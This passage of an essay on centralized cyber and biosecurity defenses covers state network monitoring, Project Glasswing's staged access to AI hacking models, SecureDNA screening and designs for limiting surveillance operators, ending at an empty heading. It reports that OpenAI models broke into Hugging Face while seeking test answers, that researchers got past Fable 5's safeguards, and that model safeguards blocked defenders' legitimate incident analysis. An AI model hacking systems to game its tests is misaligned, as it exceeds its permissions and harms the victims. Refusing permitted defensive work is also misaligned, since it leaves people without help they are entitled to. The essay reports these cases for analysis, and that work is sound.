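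Apple's Communication Safety feature uses software on a child's own phone to check for nudity in pictures the child sends or receives. It blurs those pictures and offers help. The method resembles the on-device scanning that Apple abandoned, except that no operator, including Apple, learns what the software found, so it can protect a child from grooming without watching anyone. But software on a child's phone can't stop strangers from trading pictures of that child. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, pointed out that the feature is for protecting children from sending and receiving nudity, while the European law is meant to catch adults who share abuse images.

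## State network monitoring and restricted AI security tools

People agree more about which software is malicious than about which claims are false, so protecting computer networks falls near the cyber end of Buterin's scale. That makes a central operator easier to accept. But equipment that blocks a computer's access to a criminal's server can also block its access to a newspaper, so much depends on who has to join, how much the operator sees, and who can overrule it.

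### From office sensors to national borders

The narrowest kind of state monitoring covers only the state's own networks. The United States runs a system called EINSTEIN at the points where federal agencies connect to the internet. It records which addresses communicate with each other and when, compares the traffic with "signatures" (patterns typical of known attacks), and blocks some of the matching traffic. The public's traffic passes through it only when people deal with an agency online.

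Signatures detect only attacks that someone has already described. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, compared EINSTEIN's signatures with 489 known software flaws and found that they covered 29, or 6 percent. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and spent months inside the networks of several federal departments. EINSTEIN did not detect the attack. FireEye, a private security company, discovered it after becoming a victim itself.

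A broader system checks which websites computers are trying to open. A computer has to look up a site's numerical address before opening it, and whoever answers the lookup can refuse if the site is on a list of dangerous ones. The broadest kind of system inspects traffic on the cables that connect a country to the rest of the world, including the traffic of people who never signed up for it.

### Britain, Japan and China compared

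Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs Protective DNS, a lookup service for public bodies. Central government departments must use it, while councils and hospitals can choose. The operator learns which sites an organization's computers tried to reach, but not what anybody read or wrote there. The NCSC reported that in 2018 the service handled nearly 69 billion lookups and blocked about 57 million, or one in 1,200. One infected computer can look up the same address thousands of times, so 57 million blocked lookups doesn't mean 57 million prevented attacks.

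The evidence is better for a different NCSC service, which asks hosting companies to take down phishing sites, the fake pages that steal passwords. Britain's share of the world's visible phishing hosting fell from more than 5 percent in June 2016 to about 3 percent in November 2017. Taking down a fake page requires no information about ordinary users.

The NCSC also shares its lists with internet providers such as BT, which can block the sites for their customers. The provider, not the customer, consents to this blocking. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which can intercept international traffic in bulk under a separate law. A minister must issue each bulk warrant and a judge must approve it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that an earlier version of these powers had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorized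 the warrants.

Japan's parliament passed an "active cyber defense" law in May 2025. It lets the government analyze traffic that operators of critical infrastructure agree to share. If an independent commission approves, the government can also collect, without consent, some traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan, but not traffic that stays inside the country. Software must select technical details such as addresses, times and commands, and leave out the content of messages. The police and the armed forces can also break into an attacker's server and disable it with the commission's approval. Collection is due to begin by late 2027, so there are no results yet.

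China's national filter, the Great Firewall, inspects traffic at the country's borders and blocks sites the government dislikes. Nguyen Phong Hoang and colleagues measured one of its methods, forging answers to address lookups, by testing about 411 million site names a day for nine months in 2020. They found about 311,000 blocked names, of which about 41,000 seemed to belong to innocent sites blocked by accident because their names contained a forbidden one.

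A filter in this position can attack as well as block. In 2015 Bill Marczak and colleagues described a related system, which they named the Great Cannon. It altered unencrypted traffic so that the browsers of people outside China, without their knowledge, flooded GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GreatFire, a group that helps people get around Chinese censorship.

| | Britain's Protective DNS | Japan's 2025 law | China's national filter |
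|---|---|---|---|
| What does it collect? | Names of sites that public bodies' computers look up | Technical details of shared traffic and some international traffic | Any traffic crossing the border, including readable content |
| Who consents? | The organization, except departments that must join | Infrastructure operators for shared traffic, nobody for the rest | Nobody |
| Who reviews it? | The NCSC and its parent agency, with no judge for each block | An independent commission, in advance | No body independent of the ruling party |
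| What results exist? | Counts of lookups and blocks | None yet | Outside measurements of what it blocks |

Japan's system is more intrusive than Protective DNS, so it seems right that it also has stronger outside review. Nobody will know whether the commission will refuse any requests until it has handled real ones.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks, so that they can pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to the authorities when a court orders it. On paper, this central access point has better review than any of the three national systems, because the police need a judge's permission for each target.

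In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American carriers, including Verizon and AT&T. The hackers may have had access for months to the systems the carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed much of this. They said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered police requests. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine American carriers as victims, and in August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American organizations and 80 countries.

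A list of wiretaps is valuable to a foreign spy agency because it shows which of the agency's agents the FBI suspects. Court orders don't protect the list from someone who breaks in. In the inequality that compares capture with attacks, *c* must therefore account for thieves as well as dishonest officials. The same applies to the access that on-device scanning would create.

The wiretap law is only partly to blame for the breach, since the hackers had broad access to the carriers' networks and could probably have taken the call records anyway. A Greek case shows the danger of built-in wiretapping more directly. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on wiretapping functions that Vodafone Greece had in its exchanges but wasn't using, and listened in on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

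Salt Typhoon also provides evidence for monitoring. Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, said in January 2025 that her staff had spotted the same hackers on federal networks before anyone understood the telecom campaign, and that this helped investigators uncover it. But officials advised the public to stop relying on the carriers. In December 2024 a senior CISA official urged Americans to use end-to-end encrypted calls and messages, which stay private even if an intruder controls the network. The telecom regulator ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law also requires carriers to secure their networks, then withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership.

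### Fifty organizations get a head start

An operator can also control a defense by deciding who gets the tools. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. The company gave it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". The program lets one company decide who can defend themselves first, though it doesn't monitor anyone's network traffic.

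Starting with large organizations makes sense because when a browser maker repairs its browser, everyone who uses it benefits. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. Two hundred partners is at most 0.2 percent of that number.

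Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but it gives no total for fixes. The clearest success is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 of these projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public tally had reached 37,966 findings by November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks the numbers down further, which allows a fairer comparison.

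| Whose software | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Firefox 150 | 271 found | 271 |
| Business customers using a publicly available Claude model, first three weeks | No total given | More than 2,100 |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws, May | 530 reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Open-source projects, all flaws in the public ledger, November | About 5,100 reported, excluding duplicates and withdrawals | 217 |

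The 217 fixes are about 0.6 percent of all findings, but most findings had not yet reached the maintainers who could fix them. Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of those they had received. The true share is probably higher, because VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. In September, VulnCheck had also noticed that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes while its ledger listed about 200. Even with 442 fixes, the share would be below 9 percent.

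The rows differ mostly because of who does the repairs. A company can tell its own engineers to fix its code, while a volunteer has to read a stranger's report, decide whether it is right, and write a repair that breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Was the model worth restricting?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence of a jump in exploitation ability is fairly strong, because the model did especially well on newer tests that earlier models were far from mastering.

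Epoch AI is less sure how much Mythos Preview helps find flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may have found more because they looked harder. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that older AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter than in finding them.

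The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them affects who should have access to Mythos. Attackers need exploits, while defenders mostly need to find flaws and fix them. If older models were nearly as good at finding flaws, organizations outside Glasswing with enough staff could have started work without waiting for Mythos. The restriction would then have kept more from attackers than from defenders. But exploits also help defenders, because a working exploit proves to a maintainer that a reported flaw is real.

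### Six months is not long

The head start lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model without restrictions. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different models and tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

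In a late September Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Z.ai had also released GLM-5.3 in stages. In August, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that selected security partners were getting access in controlled environments. By October, anyone could download the model.

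Checking the findings takes much longer than that. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software in six months, and that people had been able to review about 6,000 of them. At 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, more than three times the head start. Flaws that pass review must then be fixed, and users must install the fixes.

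Anthropic has responded by sending out more bug reports without having a person review them first. Its free OSS Scanner, launched in October, does this for projects whose maintainers ask for it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get warnings faster but have to sort them themselves. As of November, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 such reports, rejected 19, and rated the other six as minor. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may get more out of the scanner, but a small project with one volunteer has less time to spend on bad reports.

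### When the gatekeeper shuts out defenders

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. It gave trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone else. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes riskier requests to a weaker model. The public therefore got a version of the technology two months after the first partners, but without the abilities a security team might most want.

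Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government was worried about a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says weaker public models could find the same flaws. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

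The government may have had reasons it didn't publish. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic operates the models but is subject to government orders, so whoever was right, a hospital abroad that relied on either model lost access overnight over a dispute it had no part in.

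Safeguards can also block individual requests from defenders. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, detected an intrusion run by AI agents. Its staff asked leading commercial models to analyze records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier downloadable model, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that analyzing the more than 17,000 recorded events this way took hours instead of days. Running the model on its own computers also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company.

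The intruders were OpenAI's models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that they were trying to find the answers to tests that OpenAI's staff had set them. The attack therefore came from a company with some of the most closely controlled AI in the world, and a model that nobody controls helped stop it. This one incident doesn't show that open models are safer overall. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one safety group's tests, so the lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face would help a criminal just as much.

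Hugging Face also had the hardware and specialists to run a large model in an emergency. A school or small clinic in the same position would probably have had neither, leaving it with only the tools that had blocked it.

### Equal gains still hurt the weak

If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, as people often hope, the two gains cancel out only for defenders who actually get the help. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year against a bank and 100 against a clinic. Each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success against the bank and a 0.5 percent chance against the clinic. AI then lets the criminals make twice as many attempts, and halves each attempt's chance of success against anyone who uses AI for defense.

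| | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one break-in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, before AI | 100 | 0.1% | About 10% |
| Bank, with defensive AI | 200 | 0.05% | About 10% |
| Clinic, before AI | 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| Clinic, without defensive AI | 200 | 0.5% | 63% |
| Clinic, getting half the benefit | 200 | 0.375% | 53% |

Attack and defense both improved by a factor of two, so the bank is as secure as before. The clinic is much worse off, even if it gets the software but only has time to use it half as well. The example assumes that criminals keep attacking both targets equally, but if the bank gets harder to rob, some will presumably move on to the clinic.

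Publishing a fix can also widen the gap, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that AI can now exploit that information before users receive the update. A fix that protects people who install it quickly may therefore expose those who install it late. This happened before AI could speed it up. Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, because they had not installed the update or were running versions of Windows too old to get it.

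The unequal-access argument shows that giving strong defenders a head start helps weak ones only through the software they share, so it doesn't help protect old equipment that no partner maintains. The argument doesn't show that staged access is a mistake. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the clinic would have immediately faced criminals with better tools, and it still would have had no one to install repairs.

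### Protection that comes with the software

The clinic would do best with protection that needs no security staff, and automatic updates are the most familiar kind. In a 2009 study, Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared how quickly people got new versions of their web browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97 percent of people using Google's Chrome, which updated itself silently, had the latest version. So did 85 percent of Firefox users, whose browser asked first, and 24 percent of Opera users, who at the time had to download and install the new version themselves. People who chose Chrome may have differed from people who chose Opera, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

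An update system covers everyone and collects little about them, yet gives the vendor the power to run new code on millions of machines. The SolarWinds hackers used this power. In July 2024, a faulty but not malicious update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Like the shared spam filter, an update system rarely fails, but when it does, it fails for everybody. Judged by the four graded questions, automatic updates are a centralized defense that most people have come to tolerate.

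| | Protective DNS | Japan's traffic analysis | China's filter | Staged AI access | Automatic updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Mixed: public bodies and the people they serve | Mixed: mainly critical infrastructure | Weak: it puts the government's interests first | Mixed: partners and users of their software | Strong: everyone whose device still gets them |
| Who can refuse it? | Mixed: many organizations can, their staff can't | Weak: nobody, for most international traffic | Weak: nobody, except by evading it | Mixed: anyone can decline, but outsiders can't join | Mixed: users can often delay or disable them |
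| Who can change the rule? | Weak: the NCSC | Mixed: the government, within limits a commission checks | Weak: the state | Weak: the company or its government | Weak: the vendor |
| What if the operator turns hostile? | Mixed: it can track and block lookups, but many users can leave | Mixed: it can map foreign contacts unless the commission stops it | Weak: it can cut people off and attack others | Mixed: it can disarm defenders, who may have open models | Weak: it can run anything on the machine |

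Safer programming languages avoid this problem because the protection is part of the finished program. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers have relied on such mistakes for decades. Newer languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes before the program runs. Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in such languages. Memory mistakes made up 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24 percent in 2024, and less than 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, so the falling share wasn't just the result of a rise in other flaws. Google made other security improvements in those years and there was no comparison group, but the decline is what one would expect if the languages were responsible.

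Formal verification goes further by having engineers write a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, which a computer then checks. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to look for errors in compilers, which translate code into a form that machines can run. They reported more than 325 errors in widely used compilers. After six years of processor time, they had found none in the verified parts of a compiler called CompCert, although they found a few in its unverified parts. A proof covers only what its specification describes, and proofs have taken a lot of work. Those for seL4, a small verified core for operating systems, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. But once a proof exists, anyone can check it and use the software without having to trust the author.

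Developers can also shrink a program's attack surface, the part an attacker can reach, by removing rarely used features or turning them off by default. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) covers an Anthropic project that looked for ways to do this in 25 open-source programs. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this kind of work "the one thing that reliably works". But the 493 issues are suggestions, so the benefit depends on how many of them maintainers adopt.

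Small maintainers had free security tools years before the dispute over Glasswing. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which started in 2016, runs programs on huge numbers of odd inputs to find failures. According to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped about 1,000 open-source projects find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws by May 2025. A maintainer can reproduce a reported failure by running the program on the same input, which takes less time than judging a written argument that a flaw might exist.

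Someone still has to write the repair, and money could help most there. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has paid open-source developers to maintain widely used software since 2022, and curl is one of the projects it has supported. This makes the software safer for the German government and everyone else who uses it, but it doesn't let the government control who runs the software or see what they do with it.

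## Designs that limit what the operator can do

A defense that looks for attackers has to examine what people do, unlike one that pays volunteers to repair open-source code. Its designers can still limit what the operator learns and what it can do with that knowledge. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the ideal "provably beneficial surveillance", which would respect liberal values and still be strong enough to prevent catastrophe. Nielsen uses "provable" in the 2023 notes on Bostrom's paper to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs only where possible.

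Some people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance always ends in totalitarianism. Nielsen replies that this can't apply to surveillance that is beneficial by definition, which is correct but doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. A better argument is that few people have tried. Nielsen points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives.

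### Checking DNA without reading it

*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) argued that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what. The most developed example in biosecurity is SecureDNA, which a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022 to screen DNA orders for free. It addresses two risks. A DNA company that sends an order to a central screener may reveal a customer's trade secrets, and an attacker could learn what to avoid if the screener instead sends its list of dangerous sequences to every company.

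Scrambling both the order and the list with the same one-way function and comparing the results would not be enough. Anyone could scramble all the published gene sequences and look up the answers. As Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain, SecureDNA adds a secret key that neither side holds:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number, *M*.
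2. It disguises *M* by raising it to a random power, *β*, and sends the result to the key servers.
3. The key servers raise this number to a secret power, *k*, and send it back.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves *M* to the power *k*, and sends that to the database.
5. The database holds dangerous sequences scrambled with the same key, and reports any match.

A toy version uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let *M* be 4, *β* be 3 and *k* be 5. The company sends 4³, which leaves 18. The servers compute 18⁵, which leaves 3. The company raises that result to the fourth power, which undoes this choice of *β* and leaves 12, the same as 4⁵. The servers received only the 18, which a different *M* could also have produced with a different *β*. The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to try all the possibilities.

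No single server holds *k*. In one version of the design, five servers hold shares of it, and any three can do the calculation together without assembling the whole key. The servers change the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between changes.

The company gets a verdict and a signed receipt showing which version of the list the software checked. The database's operator can see the length of the order, which hazard it matched (if any), and possibly whether it shares pieces with another customer's order. The company still reads the whole sequence because it has to make the DNA, so the design only protects customers' privacy from the central screener. Laboratories with permission to handle a pathogen can attach a token from their biosafety officer to the order. The system then approves the order and notifies the laboratory's head, the officer and the institution's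 lawyers.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied 0.41 percent of the genes, all of which closely resembled a known hazard. Chance matches are much rarer here than false alarms were in the earlier example of the message filter, which raised ten million a day. A correct match still doesn't show that the customer is an attacker, since many of the customers with matches were probably ordinary virologists.

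Users still have to trust the foundation. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "singular root of trust" because it generates the key, issues the top-level certificates and releases the software. Splitting the key protects against theft, but anyone who took control of the foundation could make a new key or release altered software. Most of the code is public, which would help outsiders notice such changes.

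Sherman and colleagues also found a flaw without breaking the cryptography. The servers couldn't be sure who was contacting them, so a corrupted server could have posed as an honest DNA company to probe the hidden list. The researchers rated the risk as low, and a later version of the software fixed the flaw. SecureDNA's team told them that its main defense against such probing is to monitor for unusual behavior with unpublished software. So users also have to trust the foundation's monitoring, which they can't inspect.

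The system also recognizes only dangers that somebody has listed or predicted. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four recently upgraded screening programs on fragments of AI-redesigned proteins of concern. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and further upgrades improved the other two. These results are encouraging for now, but Horvitz still calls for new methods, and Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to gradually undermine SecureDNA.

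One backup is to keep encrypted records of past orders that nobody can routinely read. If a new pathogen appeared, investigators could use a key supplied by an independent authority, which Nielsen compares to a search warrant, to check whether anyone had ordered it. This might deter people who expect to survive and fear being caught. Several institutions would also have to protect the records for years.

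### Monitors that forget

An AI monitor could judge what it saw, report only a defined danger, and erase the rest. It wouldn't need a list of every conversation or hand movement that might be part of an attack, which nobody can write. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon has part of this design, because officers see only the feeds that software flags as suspicious. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether people have to choose between privacy and security, and looked for ways to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks.

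Sniffer dogs are a familiar model for limiting what an operator can learn, because a dog can check a whole suitcase but can't tell its handler what the owner's diary says. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that a dog's sniff of luggage was not a search, partly because it reveals only whether drugs are present. But dogs make mistakes, and their handlers influence them. In 2011 the Chicago Tribune found that officers in the Chicago suburbs turned up drugs or related items after 44 percent of dogs' alerts to cars, but after only 27 percent when the driver was Hispanic. In an experiment the same year, researchers led 18 handlers to expect hidden drugs or explosives where there were none. The handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches.

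If a monitor really erases everything it doesn't flag, people's privacy depends on how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose it watches eight billion people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 each day. Officers would look at eight million innocent people a day, and the average person would be wrongly flagged about once every three years. If it wrongly flagged one in a million, officers would look at 8,000 innocent people a day, and the average person would be wrongly flagged about once every 2,700 years.

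The people under such a monitor also have to trust that it runs the promised program and deletes the data it is supposed to delete. In 2024, Apple introduced a way to check this for AI requests. Its servers are meant to keep nothing after answering, Apple publishes the software they run, and a customer's phone will not send data to a server running anything else. Such schemes rely on chips that can prove what program they are running. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD chips of this kind, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This weakness is serious because the operator usually owns the building where the servers are kept.

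Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would measure weapons material and show only a red or green light, so that inspectors wouldn't learn the weapon's design. Each side had reason to worry about the device, since the host could have rigged the light or the device could have secretly recorded more than it showed. Governments never put the devices into routine use.

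A legal duty to delete data is weaker still. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held surveillance data from 2014 to 2019 because it lacked proper controls on storage and deletion. Home Secretaries had kept approving its warrants without adequately investigating signs of trouble.

Erasing the monitor's data also has a drawback for the people it protects. Someone wrongly accused can't show what the monitor detected, and auditors can't count the attacks it missed. Keeping sealed copies of the alarms would help the accused, and testing the monitor with staged attacks would help the auditors.

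### Three signatures a week

Authority can also be split so that no party can act alone. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies couldn't switch off a rival's data center while an ally's kept running. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

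The hardware runs only if it receives three signatures, and otherwise it stops. The signing bodies learn nothing about what anyone is computing. Buterin also considers the inconvenience of connecting every week an advantage, because it would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

Because the hardware needs all three signatures to keep running, any one body can stop it by withholding its own. Suppose each body has an independent 10 percent chance of being captured.

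| Rule for keeping the hardware running | Chance that captured bodies can stop it | Chance that captured bodies can keep it running against the others' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must sign | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three must sign | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Buterin's rule makes sense if the main fear is that someone will refuse to stop dangerous AI. But it also gives each body the power to threaten everyone who depends on the hardware, and an honest mistake could harm them too. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design systems like this, had to rerun an election because one of three trustees had lost a key and nobody could count the votes without it. The association changed its rule so that two of the three keys would be enough.

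The numbers in the table also depend on the three bodies being independent. Bostrom notes that at one point during the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Even independent parties can choose to cooperate. Germany's Luca app stored restaurant guests' contact details so that unlocking them required both the health office and the restaurant. In late 2021, police in Mainz used this data to look for witnesses to a fatal fall and contacted 21 guests. The law allowed the data to be used only for tracing infections, but according to the app's makers, the health office simulated an infection and the restaurant released the data.

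Buterin argues that armies would be harder to exempt from a technical all-or-nothing rule than from a legal shutdown. A government could still secretly order hardware without the lock, or engineers could remove the lock from hardware they already control. Random inspections would catch some of this. Hardware sold before the scheme began would have no lock, so the pause would become effective only as owners replaced that hardware.

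*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a broader "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt AI development, which would be built before governments decide whether to use it. It rates the risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI as low under this plan, but the risk of a bad political order becoming permanent as medium. That seems fair, because the Off Switch involves monitoring and enforcement as well as stopping hardware.

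### Watching the watchers

David Brin proposed two-way transparency in *The Transparent Society* (1998). The system collects records of what the operator does and publishes them. Citizens have to trust that the records are complete and that somebody can act on them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that mutual openness doesn't make unequal people equal. For example, a driver who learns a police officer's name still can't arrest the officer.

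The evidence suggests that visibility helps limit what operators do when outsiders also have power over them. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and a company that issues them could once issue a false one without anyone noticing. Public logs of certificates made false ones easier to detect. In 2015 they helped Google discover that Symantec, then a major issuer, had created certificates for Google's sites without permission. After further problems, the main browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. By contrast, when researchers in Washington, DC, randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers, they found no clear effect on the use of force or on complaints. Anyone could read the certificate logs, and browser makers could punish Symantec, whereas police departments usually control their own footage.

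Publicity can also help attackers, which is why Monrad and colleagues want "strategic ambiguity" in DNA screening. A public list of each supplier's failures would help citizens judge the system, but it would also show an attacker which suppliers to order from. Publishing overall results and letting independent inspectors see the details might be a reasonable compromise, though the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

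A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, defends an earlier article on the possible benefits of mass surveillance. It concedes that critics fairly faulted the article for not showing how to obtain those benefits in practice. Much writing in Brin's tradition has the same gap. People under surveillance have little control over whether the powerful open their own records, and the powerful have the most reason to refuse.

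### Definitions, standby and repeal

In each design, somebody has to decide what counts as a threat. Each design may also give the operator more power than it uses at first, and may depend on laws that a later government can change.

| | Who defines the threat? | What would expand its use? | What remains if the law changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DNA screening | The people who compile the list | Adding other sequences, though it can search only DNA | The encryption, until somebody changes the software |
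| AI monitor that erases | Whoever writes its instructions | A new instruction, or an order to stop erasing | Very little |
| Hardware pause | Each signing body, by refusing to sign | New hardware that accepts separate signatures for each user | The lock on existing hardware |
| Visible watchers | Lawmakers and courts | Depends on the system they watch | Records that people have already copied |

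A consortium of more than 30 organizations now helps define which DNA is dangerous. Its members include DNA companies and all the major makers of screening tools, and they have classified over 1.1 million sequences by consensus, according to Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*. A broad group is harder to capture than a single agency, but many of its members will have to follow the rules it writes, which gives them a reason to keep the list short. As with the secret lists of abuse images, outsiders can't check whether somebody has added a harmless gene to block a competitor.

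Nielsen also points out that an operator can see a danger and fail to recognize it. A military officer who knew only nineteenth-century physics could have toured the Manhattan Project without understanding what it was for. A narrow design that reports only predefined dangers therefore can't provide what Bostrom wants, which is a general ability to survive dangers that nobody has foreseen. A general AI monitor comes closer, but its flexibility also makes it easy to turn against dissidents.

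Bostrom addresses the second problem in his discussion of standby surveillance. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey that rule for many years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove, and a later ruler could switch them on. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". His safeguard, requiring several parties to approve each use, is part of a wider idea called "structured transparency", which would also show each official only the information they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system with structured transparency, but leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

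The danger of a standby system depends on what separates it from full use. A government that captured SecureDNA could not use it to read email, because the equipment handles only DNA. To misuse home cameras that require a warrant, it would only need to ignore that rule. The intruders who used Vodafone Greece's dormant wiretapping functions didn't need to control the government. A standby system is therefore safer if expanding it would require new equipment that takes years to install and people would notice.

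Technical limits can also outlast the law that created them, but not indefinitely. Nielsen, who likens cryptography to a programmable separation of powers, acknowledges that someone with a gun can force people to hand over their keys. A government can order a company to change its software. But these measures take more people and time than repealing a law that already has little support, so opponents have a chance to resist.

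### Have the limits held?

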